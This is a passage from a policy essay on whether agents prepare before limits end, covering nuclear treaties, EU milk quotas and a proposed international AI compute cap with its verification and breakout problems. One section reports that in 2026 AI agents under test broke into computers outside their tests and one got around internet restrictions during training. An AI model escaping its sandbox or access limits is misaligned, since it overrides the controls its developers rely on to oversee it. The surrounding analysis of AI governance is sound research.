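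The treaty's approaching end affected planning. In 2023, a bipartisan commission appointed by the US Congress recommended preparing to load reserve warheads, mostly because of Russia's behaviour and China's growing arsenal. But no surge in deployed warheads became public before the treaty expired. In January 2025, the US State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limit. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same.

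This is only moderately good evidence of restraint. Inspectors had not visited a missile base since March 2020, and Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, so a modest increase might have gone unnoticed. Both countries also had little reason to rush, because having capacity that is legal, already paid for and ready to use within months provides most of the benefit of starting early without the blame.

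### Farmers before the end of milk quotas

Each EU country had a milk quota from 1984, which it divided among its farms. A reform in 2003 set 31 March 2015 as the end date, and ministers confirmed it in 2008. This gave farmers longer and more reliable notice than most producers have had before a limit ended. In 2008 ministers also raised most quotas by 1 per cent a year for five years, so that the change would be smaller when the quotas ended.

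Dairy farmers began expanding before the EU's milk quotas ended. The Dutch dairy herd grew by nearly a tenth, from about 1.48 million cows in 2010 to about 1.62 million on 1 April 2015, the day after the quotas ended. In Ireland, the government and the industry published a plan in 2010 to raise milk output by half within ten years, and processors built new plants to handle it. The farmers expanded early because they expected to sell more milk and knew that a calf takes about two years to become a milking cow, not because they were trying to beat a foreign rival.

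None of this violated the quotas, but unlike a battleship design, which could be set aside until the limit ended, a larger herd produced milk while the quotas still applied. If a country exceeded its national quota, the farmers responsible had to pay a levy of €278 for each tonne over the limit.

| Season | Countries over quota | Total levies | Excess milk implied by the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 8 | €409 million | 1.5 million tonnes |
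| 2014/15, the last | 12 | €818 million | 2.9 million tonnes |

The fines doubled in the last season, even though milk prices fell after Russia banned EU dairy products in August 2014. A farmer who expected to need the cows in April had good reason to pay the fine in March instead of selling them. But high prices in the previous season had also encouraged expansion, and the annual 1 per cent quota increases had stopped, so the expected end of the quotas does not explain the whole rise.

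The amount was only about 2 per cent of EU production. Many countries never reached their quotas, and in 2013/14 the EU as a whole was still several per cent below the combined limit. The expected end of a limit matters little to producers it doesn't restrain. The surge came from places such as the Netherlands and Ireland, where the quota had been holding back farmers who could produce cheaply.

The preparations were easy to see because dairies recorded deliveries, governments counted cows and companies announced their new plants. Expansion was legal, so this visibility did not discourage it and may have encouraged neighbours to expand too. This is also the only one of the five cases in which exceeding the limit had a fixed price. Farmers could compare that price with the cost of waiting, whereas a government deciding whether to break an arms treaty has to guess how its rivals will respond.

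### Limits that ended without a surge

Some limits expired with little sign of a rush beforehand. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, part of the SALT talks, expired in October 1977 after five years. Both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. When the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009, the parties again said they would continue in its spirit. They signed New START four months later.

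In both cases, governments expected another agreement to follow. By 2009, both arsenals had also fallen well below the START ceilings. A country with fewer warheads than a treaty allows gains nothing immediate when the treaty expires, as was true of French farmers producing below quota when quotas ended in April 2015. These endings are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a tightly binding limit ends with no likely successor.

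The United States and Russia faced the end of similar limits in 2009, when relations were fairly good, and in 2026, during a war in Ukraine that had wrecked them. There was no publicly known surge before either date. So bad relations and a known end date, even together, need not lead to visible defection in the last months. But New START left both sides with large reserves of warheads that they could load later, and a limit without such reserves might have produced a different result.

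### What caused the preparations?

In the Soviet and Japanese cases, worsening relations could have caused both the end of the limits and the preparation for it, so these cases don't prove that expecting an end makes states prepare. In 1961, Khrushchev was in a dispute with the West over Berlin and wanted to look strong. According to the American estimate of that September, the dispute "almost certainly played a major role" in the decision to resume testing at that time. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933. A government on that course would probably have wanted larger battleships whether or not the naval treaties had a final date.

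If site work had been going on for a year by September 1961, it began before Khrushchev renewed his ultimatum over Berlin in June, so Berlin can't have been the original reason. But relations had been bad before then, notably after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, so diplomatic tension could still have been a reason. The same estimate gives a third cause, which had little to do with diplomacy. The moratorium itself added to the pressure to end it, because the longer it lasted, the more weapons needed testing, especially those for missile defence.

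Preparations that look like a response to a limit's end can also help bring it about. Japan's navy already wanted freedom to build what it liked, including bigger ships, and ending the naval treaties was a way to get it. A government that has invested in preparing for a limit to end may likewise care less about renewing it.

The choice of cases makes this worse. Historians have written much more about the Tsar Bomba and *Yamato*, because both were spectacular, than about limits that lapsed without incident. Studying only the famous breakdowns makes preparation seem more common than it was. But some successful secret preparation may never have come to light, which would make it seem less common. Nobody knows which error is larger.

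A fair test would compare many similar limits between parties on similar terms, some with a fixed end and some without. Dal Bó could arrange that in a laboratory by rolling a die, but no historical case allows such a clean comparison. The milk quotas come closest, because the end date was set years ahead, the producers had no quarrel with one another that might explain the growth in herds, and the last season can be compared with earlier ones. The herds grew largely because farmers expected to be free to use them. But these were businesses that risked, at worst, a levy and some unprofitable cows. For states, the historical evidence shows which preparations were possible much more clearly than it shows how much of them an end date caused.

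## What could be stockpiled, trained in secret or kept ready under an AI cap

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives the most detailed estimates of what countries could prepare during an AI agreement. It describes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A restrains new algorithms and automated AI research while letting the world's stock of chips keep growing, so it isn't a compute cap. But a cap on training alone would also leave developers with far more computing power than they could legally use to build better models.

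### Chips that serve customers

A cap on training leaves companies free to run existing models for customers, and most of the chips they use for this can also train models. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that leading companies use about half of their computing budget for research and training. He suggests a law requiring them to use 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks such a rule would be easy to enforce and might slow AI progress by 25 or 50 per cent. But on the day the law lapsed, a company that had obeyed it could multiply its computing for research and training by five, without buying more chips, by moving all its customer computing to that work.

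The stock would also grow while the cap was in force. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so it is 64 times larger after three years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock had doubled about every seven months since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. Plan A assumes faster growth than either. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or more than a hundredfold in three years. From 2034 it grows by about 25 to 100 per cent a year.

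Six-month doubling is therefore somewhat faster than recent growth, and recent growth might not continue under a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to plan and build, and that investors hesitate to spend vast sums while returns are uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A cap would also remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, which is to train the next model. Chip purchases should then grow only as fast as customer demand for AI, unless buyers are stocking up for the end of the cap. A rise in purchases that customer demand couldn't explain would be a warning sign, although rapid growth in AI use could hide it.

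### Buying before the rules change

Chinese technology companies have repeatedly rushed to buy hardware when they expected new restrictions. In October 2022, the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed weaker versions that it could still sell there. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter controls. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s, one of the weaker versions, due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. The United States restricted the A800 in October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries were due, so ordering early did not guarantee getting the chips.

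In 2025 Chinese firms tried again with the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules. According to The Information, a technology news site, they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. In April the US government began requiring a licence to export them.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese firms had been stockpiling Samsung's version since early that year because they expected US controls. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The US introduced the controls in December.

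These companies were buying ahead of a restriction that could stop later purchases, whereas developers who expect a compute cap to end could still buy chips afterwards. Those developers would have a reason to hurry only if they expected a queue. A queue is quite likely, because few firms make the chips and every developer would want more of them at the same time. Some of the 2025 orders also reflected ordinary demand, since Chinese use of AI was growing quickly. Still, the purchases show that firms will commit billions of dollars in anticipation of a rule change that no government has yet announced.

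### How much could a country hide?

Plan A depends on inspectors finding nearly all existing AI chips. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5 per cent, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Inspectors would look for large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, and trace other chips through sales records. The project calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that their owner gains a decisive advantage. For China alone, the project's median forecast of the undetected share is about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

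A rough calculation supports the long delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By this rule, an explosion that would take a year on all the world's chips would take about 19 years on 1.5 per cent of them and about 40 years on 0.5 per cent. Kokotajlo argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that today's leading companies could do it in a few months. In that case, he concludes, the danger without an agreement is even more alarming than the danger of cheating.

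The decade may not apply to a compute cap, because Plan A also slows the discovery of new algorithms and a cap might not. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds a year, then after about four years 1.5 per cent of today's chips could do what all of them can do today. The legal projects would have improved too, so the hidden project would not necessarily be ahead. But in much less than a decade it could build a model that is dangerous even if others are more advanced, such as one that can design weapons.

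Smuggling provides independent evidence of how easily chips can be hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

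These chips are missing from the records that inspectors would rely on, or are listed under the wrong buyer. Inspectors could still find them. China has no reason to help enforce American export rules, but a treaty would give it a reason to declare most of its chips, and many of them are probably in large commercial data centres. The wide range of estimates, from 300,000 chips to 1.6 million, is a bigger problem because inspectors couldn't easily tell when they had found them all.

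A country could break a low cap with few hidden chips. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, those chips running at half their maximum speed could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days. In a year they could do about a hundred times that much computation. It would therefore be much easier to carry out a secret run that violates the agreement than one large enough to win a race.

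Pre-training in secret just before the cap ends is also less useful when there are many legal chips. Once the cap ended, a rival that could use 660,000 chips efficiently in a single training run could repeat the hidden project's year of computation in under four days. The secret project would keep whatever its staff had learned, but its model would soon lose its value. A developer with a large legal stock has little reason to risk a secret run, much as the United States and Russia had little reason to exceed New START while they held spare warheads. Secret training is more attractive to a country with few legal chips, or under an agreement that keeps everyone's stock small.

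### Buildings, algorithms, data and staff

A developer also needs data centres to house its chips. Finke bases his proposed notice period on a record construction time of four months, and gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a data centre that uses a gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Both figures are for unusually quick projects, so a typical builder without land, permits or a power connection would probably need longer. A developer that finishes its buildings during the cap can skip this wait when the cap ends.

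Such readiness can also be defensive. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating two years into a pause catches up in less than six months. A leader that started building only after discovering the violation could easily finish too late. So even a government that never intends to break out of the cap has good reason to keep finished data centres and a power supply available, and its rival can't tell this apart from preparation for a race.

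Algorithms are easier to stockpile than buildings. Under Plan A, companies may study new methods but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that a country leaving the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. A compute cap without such a ban would create a smaller backlog, because developers would apply each improvement as soon as they found it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and the stock of chips grew 64-fold over three years, a training run on all the chips would then have about 1,700 times the effective compute of one before the cap. Developers would gain a factor of 27 from better algorithms during the cap, and the remaining factor of 64 from extra chips when it ended.

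Those figures may overstate the improvement in algorithms, because researchers can't confirm that a method works in very large models without training one. In an online discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, one commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a cap on training would hold back much of the research that it formally permits. Another participant expected researchers to find a learning method efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. In that case, chip counts and construction times would offer little protection.

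A shortage of data may not slow developers for long either. Kokotajlo thinks it matters less for AI research than for other work, because AI systems can generate much of the data they need. Chips officially serving customers could therefore also generate data for future training, and a cap that counts only training operations would allow this.

There are no comparable estimates for staff. Running a very large training project takes engineers who have done it before, and under a long cap some would leave and the rest would get out of practice. AI companies would be better placed than the American nuclear testers of 1961, whose Pacific task force had disbanded, because AI engineers could keep running large data centres for customers and training small models. A shortage of experienced staff would probably delay a restart by less than a shortage of buildings or chips, but this is a guess.

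### The dry-tinder objection

Davidson compares an intelligence explosion to a fire approaching a city. The inhabitants stop it outside the gates, then fill the city with wooden structures to study the fire, so if it gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before. In Plan A, the wood represents mainly chips, whose stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

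These times depend heavily on the fivefold figure. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so a tenfold increase makes it only about 3.2 times as fast. After a 64-fold increase, a year's work would take about 46 days on Gan's assumption and about 20 on the AI Futures Project's. Either would leave governments very little time to react.

According to Forethought, the tinder makes the agreement less stable, because a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and a government that fears this has a reason to move first. Forethought also says the tinder would make a race after the agreement collapsed more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement, and that more countries and companies would have enough chips to take part.

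The objection matters more to people who are relatively optimistic about AI. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone has little to lose if it becomes a hundred times faster. But suppose that without a deal, a shortage of computing power would prevent any explosion, and the risk of extinction would be 10 per cent. An agreement that removed the shortage and then collapsed could make things much worse.

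Earlier writers on AI used a similar argument against any pause. They worried about compute overhang, which they called hardware overhang, and some concluded that developers should keep using the best hardware so that progress stayed gradual. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* rejects this conclusion, calling it "suicidal" to race ahead while researchers are so far from knowing how to make AI safe. One can accept that an overhang is dangerous without deciding to race ahead. Davidson draws a different conclusion, that a slowdown should limit the chips themselves.

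How much an overhang matters also depends on what happens when training resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures overhang by how far leading developers could quickly scale up their training runs if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. It discusses whether a developer that resumes would catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or only return to its old rate of progress. In the second case, the cap causes a lasting delay. There is reason to expect something in between, because developers could start larger runs at once, but each run takes weeks or months, and they usually want to see how one model turns out before designing the next.

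Evidence from other technologies is thin. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked at naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011, a period that includes the naval treaties. A first reading of the data suggested that the United States, and possibly Italy, built up an overhang between the world wars, but that the other great powers did not. Warships are also a poor comparison, because a country can't convert a stock of permitted ships into larger ones the way a developer can switch chips from serving customers to training.

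### Mutually assured compute destruction

To address dry tinder, the AI Futures Project proposes that the new chips should not outlast the agreement. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo prefers foreign sites because missiles aimed at data centres near Washington could start a world war. He expects the owners to wreck their own chips before a rival could capture them.

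Davidson sees three ways this could fail. Inspectors might detect a violation too slowly, which is a serious problem if an intelligence explosion takes two weeks. Kokotajlo also thinks monthly audits would be inadequate and wants companies to publish their research data centres' activity in real time. Destruction could also come too late, especially if the violator had already copied its models elsewhere or prepared to defend its data centres. Finally, with three or more powers, some data centres would be within reach of only one rival, so the United States might have to rely on China to stop a breakout in Europe.

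Davidson worries most about whether a government would go through with destroying a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own data centres too. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and perhaps the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

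China would have an additional reason to hesitate. Plan A gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent, but the two countries' reserves of chips are in proportion to the computing power each had before the deal. If only the reserves survived, China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much.

Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be expensive, because governments would threaten it over tariffs if it were cheap. They should be willing to accept the expense only to stop something they fear even more, such as a rival that is about to become all-powerful. But he concedes that they might not destroy anything in a less frightening case. He imagines that a future president strongly favours AI and some American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are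 not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be much better than the current situation, because several years of slower progress would have come first.

This reply only partly answers Davidson. A government certain of disaster would probably act, but real governments are more likely to be unsure, and an intelligence explosion could be over before they decided what to do. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then lead those systems to destroy a large part of the world economy.

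Let q be the chance that the rival carries out the threat after a breakout. If it does, both sides return to an ordinary race worth R. If it doesn't, the violator gets T. With the four payoffs used earlier, complying is at least as good as breaking out if q is at least about 0.32, the same threshold as for the continuation probability. This again rises to 0.63 if accumulating chips raise T to 5.0. The violator would also suffer economic losses from the destruction, which lowers the required q. But as chips accumulate, the required q rises, while a government probably becomes less willing to destroy its own data centres because more of its economy depends on them.

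Deterring a breakout doesn't remove the reason to stockpile. In the earlier renegotiation example, extra chips raised their owner's payoff in a race from 1.0 to 1.4. If a rival would destroy the chips with probability q, the expected benefit of buying them is 0.4 × (1 − q). At q = 0.32, which is just enough to prevent a breakout at first, the expected benefit is still about two-thirds of the full 0.4. Reducing it to a tenth would require q = 0.9. The chips also earn money from customers until then, so many companies would buy them whatever happened later.

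The threat has even less effect on preparations that can survive an attack on data centres, such as algorithms, data, trained models and experienced staff. A country that expected such an attack would have good reason to invest more in these, and in ways to protect its data centres or strike first. The threat also might not apply if the agreement expired on schedule, because nobody would have broken a promise and a government might find it very hard to justify destroying a rival's lawful property. Mutually assured compute destruction is therefore mainly a punishment for breakout, and it discourages stockpiling only if buyers are nearly certain that their chips would not survive the end of the deal.

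### Freezing the chips instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, developers would have to build the hardware before they could race at full speed, so everyone else would get months or years of warning. Starting with few chips would also make it easier to change course, because governments could build more later, whereas cutting back from a large stock would mean destroying valuable property.

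Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with this variant, but he prefers his own for several reasons. Governments can switch off chips but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of familiar ones. Finally, he argued that if the safest design needed ten times as much computing power, a world with a growing stock of chips could soon supply it, while a world with a fixed stock would have to work ten times more slowly. Davidson also thinks growth through computing power is probably safer as long as the agreement holds, and adds that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

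They disagree mainly about how likely the agreement is to last. If it is very likely to last, the extra chips are useful and the danger they pose may never materialize. If the parties already expect it to end, the case for freezing the stock is stronger, because a freeze limits what a country can gain from preparing even if nobody trusts the threat of destruction. A freeze would also be more expensive for companies, which would lose chips they could legally have used to serve customers.

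### What companies kept running in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly because their AI agents, while being tested, had broken into computers outside the tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in some of the company's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It kept preparing its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for release and began offering it to selected customers on 3 September.

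OpenAI announced a broader pause later in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would stop other training, evaluation and tool use by its "most capable models". Taken literally, this would have allowed OpenAI to keep training less capable models and to let its most capable ones answer customers without tools.

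Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after publishing that report. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. During its current six-week delay of pre-training, the company has continued smaller-scale research. This fits its earlier pattern of stopping particular activities that it considered risky and carrying on with much of the rest.

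This is weak evidence about a compute cap. The companies chose what to stop and when to resume, and no rival had promised to stop too, so neither had an agreement to cheat on. The pauses were also too short to affect long-term plans, since a company that expected to resume in two or six weeks had no reason to cancel construction or change its chip orders. Outsiders could not check most of what either company was doing. A better test would be a pause that lasted at least a year, bound several competitors and had an end date they all knew, with public records of their chip purchases before and after the announcement.

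## Whether open-ended or renewable terms remove the incentive to prepare

If a known end date makes cooperation break down, a treaty without one helps only if it changes when governments and companies expect the cap to stop binding, or how much they could gain by being ready when it does. Most agreements in other fields have an end date, and the usual reasons for one also apply to a compute cap.

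### Why states usually choose a finite term

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos draws on a random sample of 234 agreements between states from 1925 to 2004. More of them have a finite term than an unlimited one. According to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), just over half of environmental agreements are finite, compared with more than 80 per cent of economic ones. The average agreement also has a withdrawal clause. Many finite agreements are renewable in practice, because the parties follow them with one or more new agreements.

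States that write an end date into a treaty depart from the legal default. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally may not leave a treaty that mentions neither an end nor an exit, unless the parties meant to allow it. Koremenos attributes end dates to uncertainty about who will gain from cooperating. Her coders judged that 60 per cent of the agreements faced high uncertainty, meaning that later events could greatly change how the parties shared the gains, or that nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. A government that fears a bad bargain will accept a five-year term more readily than a permanent one. Her model in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) predicts more finite terms when uncertainty is greater and when states are more averse to risk, and fewer when such terms are more burdensome.

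Her main example is a series of coffee agreements. In 1962, exporting countries wanted quotas to keep prices up but could not agree on permanent shares. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers were growing fast and expected to deserve larger shares later. A short agreement with a promise to renegotiate gave each of them a reason to comply until it ended. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share of the total quota had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos counts the series as successful cooperation, although each agreement expired.

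Nobody knows which country will lead in AI in five years or how dangerous the next models will be, so by her reasoning governments should prefer a compute cap with a short term that they can renegotiate. A finite term may also be quicker to settle. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that states took twice as long to bargain over agreements without a finite term. Such a delay would be a serious problem in AI, where the leading models change within months.

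These findings explain which terms states accept, but not what the parties do as the end approaches. Uncertainty may not fully explain the terms, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions surrounding a negotiation strongly influence the length states choose. The coffee agreements also point to a drawback. If each new agreement reflects how much the parties can now produce, a country that expands its capacity has a better claim next time. Expanding capacity meant more trees for coffee and would mean more chips under a compute cap.

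### A fixed term with a vote

Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. The parties might also have to restrict developers' preparations for non-renewal, which Finke expects would make the agreement harder to enforce. He grades a fixed time limit "low" on accuracy, meaning how well the end of the cap would track whether AI had become safe, and "high" on precedent and on how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met.

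The harm a renewal vote does depends on how likely people think renewal is. Suppose the parties must renew a cap every year, and a breakout goes unanswered until the next vote. With the four payoffs used earlier, compliance is the better choice if the chance of renewal is at least 0.32. The table compares three expectations. Its last column shows the expected gain from buying chips a year in advance, assuming they would raise their owner's payoff in the first year of a race from 1.0 to 1.4.

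| Chance of renewal each year | Value of complying | Value of breaking out now | Better choice | Gain from having chips ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.00 | 12.20 | Comply | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.20 | Comply | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 3.13 | 3.45 | Break out | 0.32 |

If the chance of renewal is 0.5, a government has good reason both to obey the cap and to prepare for its end. Suppose that holding the extra chips for a year costs 0.1 in interest and ageing hardware. Buying them a year early is then worthwhile whenever the chance of renewal is below 0.75. Between 0.32 and 0.75, the government stockpiles chips while complying with the cap. If the chips earn enough from customers to cover the holding cost, even a 0.9 chance of renewal does not discourage the purchase.

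The three rows could also be successive years of the same cap. Suppose everyone expects the chance of renewal to be 90 per cent this year, 50 per cent next year and 20 per cent from then on. Breaking out is the better choice in the third year and, by backward induction, in the first two years as well. A 90 per cent chance of renewal at the next vote therefore doesn't remove the incentive to break out if everyone can see that support for the cap is falling.

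Longer terms make each renewal worth more. A year of mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more to each party than a year of racing, so a five-year renewal is worth 7.5. If q is the chance of renewal at each vote, a government that breaks out in the last year before a vote gains 0.7 and gives up an expected 7.5q / (1 − q). Complying is at least as good if q is about 0.09 or more, compared with 0.32 when the parties vote every year. A company that can get surplus chips within a year also has little reason to hold them during most of a five-year term, whereas under annual renewal every year is the last before a vote.

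That calculation holds only if there is always another vote. Finke mentions only one extension, so anyone who expects the talks on conditions for relaxing the cap to fail knows that the seventh year is the last. By strict backward induction, an extension that cannot be repeated only delays the start of the unraveling by two years. The parties could avoid the unraveling by agreeing on the conditions, which would carry the cap into a new phase. Whether it happens therefore depends on whether they expect the talks to succeed, and a government that wants the cap to end can make them fail.

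### Unlimited duration

Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. A review conference would meet every three years, but the cap would not depend on its outcome. Only the Executive Council could amend the main text, and only by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so neither could relax the agreement alone. Scher and colleagues expect this to protect the agreement from short-term pressure.

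However, treaties meant to last indefinitely can still end. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences after 30 years and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after 32. START and New START, which had fixed terms, together limited American and Russian arsenals for about as long. Four treaties are too few for a statistical comparison, but there is no sign among them that an unlimited term made a treaty last longer.

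Elections can also give an open-ended agreement an approximate end date. The Paris climate agreement has no expiry, but parties could not withdraw during its first three years and then had to give a year's notice. As Finke describes, the United States decided to leave soon after the agreement took effect, left once the three years had passed, soon rejoined, and started the process again four years later. Anyone who followed American politics could have estimated when the next exit might come. Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not fully solve this, because the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw. Finke thinks a country outside the agreement that was about to overtake its members might count as such a change.

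An unlimited term helps most when the parties expect the cap to end eventually but have no idea when. *AI 2040* warns that even a well-run halt to AI development "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Suppose this means an even chance of lasting ten years, with the same risk each year. The cap then has a 0.93 chance of surviving any given year, far above the 0.32 needed for compliance. Buying chips a year early would bring an expected gain of only 0.03. If governments expected the same cap to end on a known day ten years ahead, the unraveling argument would apply in full.

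Two caps with similar expected lives can create very different incentives. But the risk of a cap ending is unlikely to be the same every year. It would rise before an American election, after a suspicious chip purchase or when a new algorithm made the limit look outdated, and everyone would see it rise at the same time. An unlimited term prevents a countdown from starting on the day of signature, but one could still start later.

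The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, shows how a fixed term can become an unlimited one. It took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. Koremenos cites its negotiation as an example of states choosing a finite term because they were uncertain about the future. In May 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Some non-aligned governments had preferred a series of fixed terms, because each renewal would have given them a chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. They gave up that leverage in return for regular reviews and a list of disarmament goals.

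The parties at the 1995 conference had different options from those at the conference Finke describes. The treaty allowed them to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, and did not list expiry as an option. Governments planning for 1995 therefore did not know how long the treaty would continue, but they had much less reason to prepare for it to end suddenly. Extending it for a single fixed period would have set a definite end date. The parties instead extended it indefinitely, but they kept the right to withdraw, which North Korea used eight years later.

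A compute cap could copy this sequence, with a first term long enough to learn how inspections work, followed by a decision only about how long the cap should continue. This might be harder to agree on than it was for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of that treaty's members had no nuclear weapons programme to give up, whereas the two most important members of a compute cap would have the most to gain from leaving it.

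### Notice periods

When a party gives notice under a withdrawal clause, the other side learns its exit date, and the agreement then has a short fixed term. In Salmi's model, the reason to comply disappears during that term, and both sides could start racing on the day of the notice.

Finke's four months would keep this period short. With the usual payoffs, four months of mutual compliance are worth 0.5 more to each party than four months of racing, and a year is worth 1.5 more. A longer notice period therefore puts more cooperation at risk of unraveling, but it also gives the remaining parties more time to respond. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so most require longer notice. He would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

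The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, mainly so that inspectors can certify that the departing state will be unable to build dangerous AI. During that year the state would have to help the inspectors and hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it seemed to be building superintelligence after leaving, it could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes. Scher and colleagues write that these requirements go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

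If the other parties could enforce this clause, an orderly exit would not allow a state to race. A company that had stockpiled chips in anticipation of its government's withdrawal would lose them before the withdrawal took effect. The clause is therefore one of the few duration terms that directly lower the value of preparing.

It also gives a state that wants to race a reason to give no notice, hide its plans for as long as possible and then defy the agreement openly. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal shortly before it took effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that one more day's notice was enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme.

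Enforcement would be hardest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The coalition could probably force a small country to surrender its chips, but neither superpower could face comparable pressure except from the other. The Executive Council would also have to approve who takes control of the departing country's chips. Since the Council makes amendments and orders surprise inspections by consensus, a departing superpower might be able to delay its own disarmament while it remained a member. If both superpowers left together, no remaining member would be strong enough to certify either of them. The clause therefore discourages a single country from preparing to leave, but does little about a general collapse.

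### Ending the cap when a test is met

An agreement could end when specified progress has been made instead of on a set date. Finke found no criteria for ending the treaty as a whole in any of eight arms-control and environmental agreements, so a compute cap with relaxation conditions would have little precedent. The proposed conditions include expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a joint international project that takes over the most advanced AI development. None of these has a date, so nobody could plan a breakout for the month before the cap ends.

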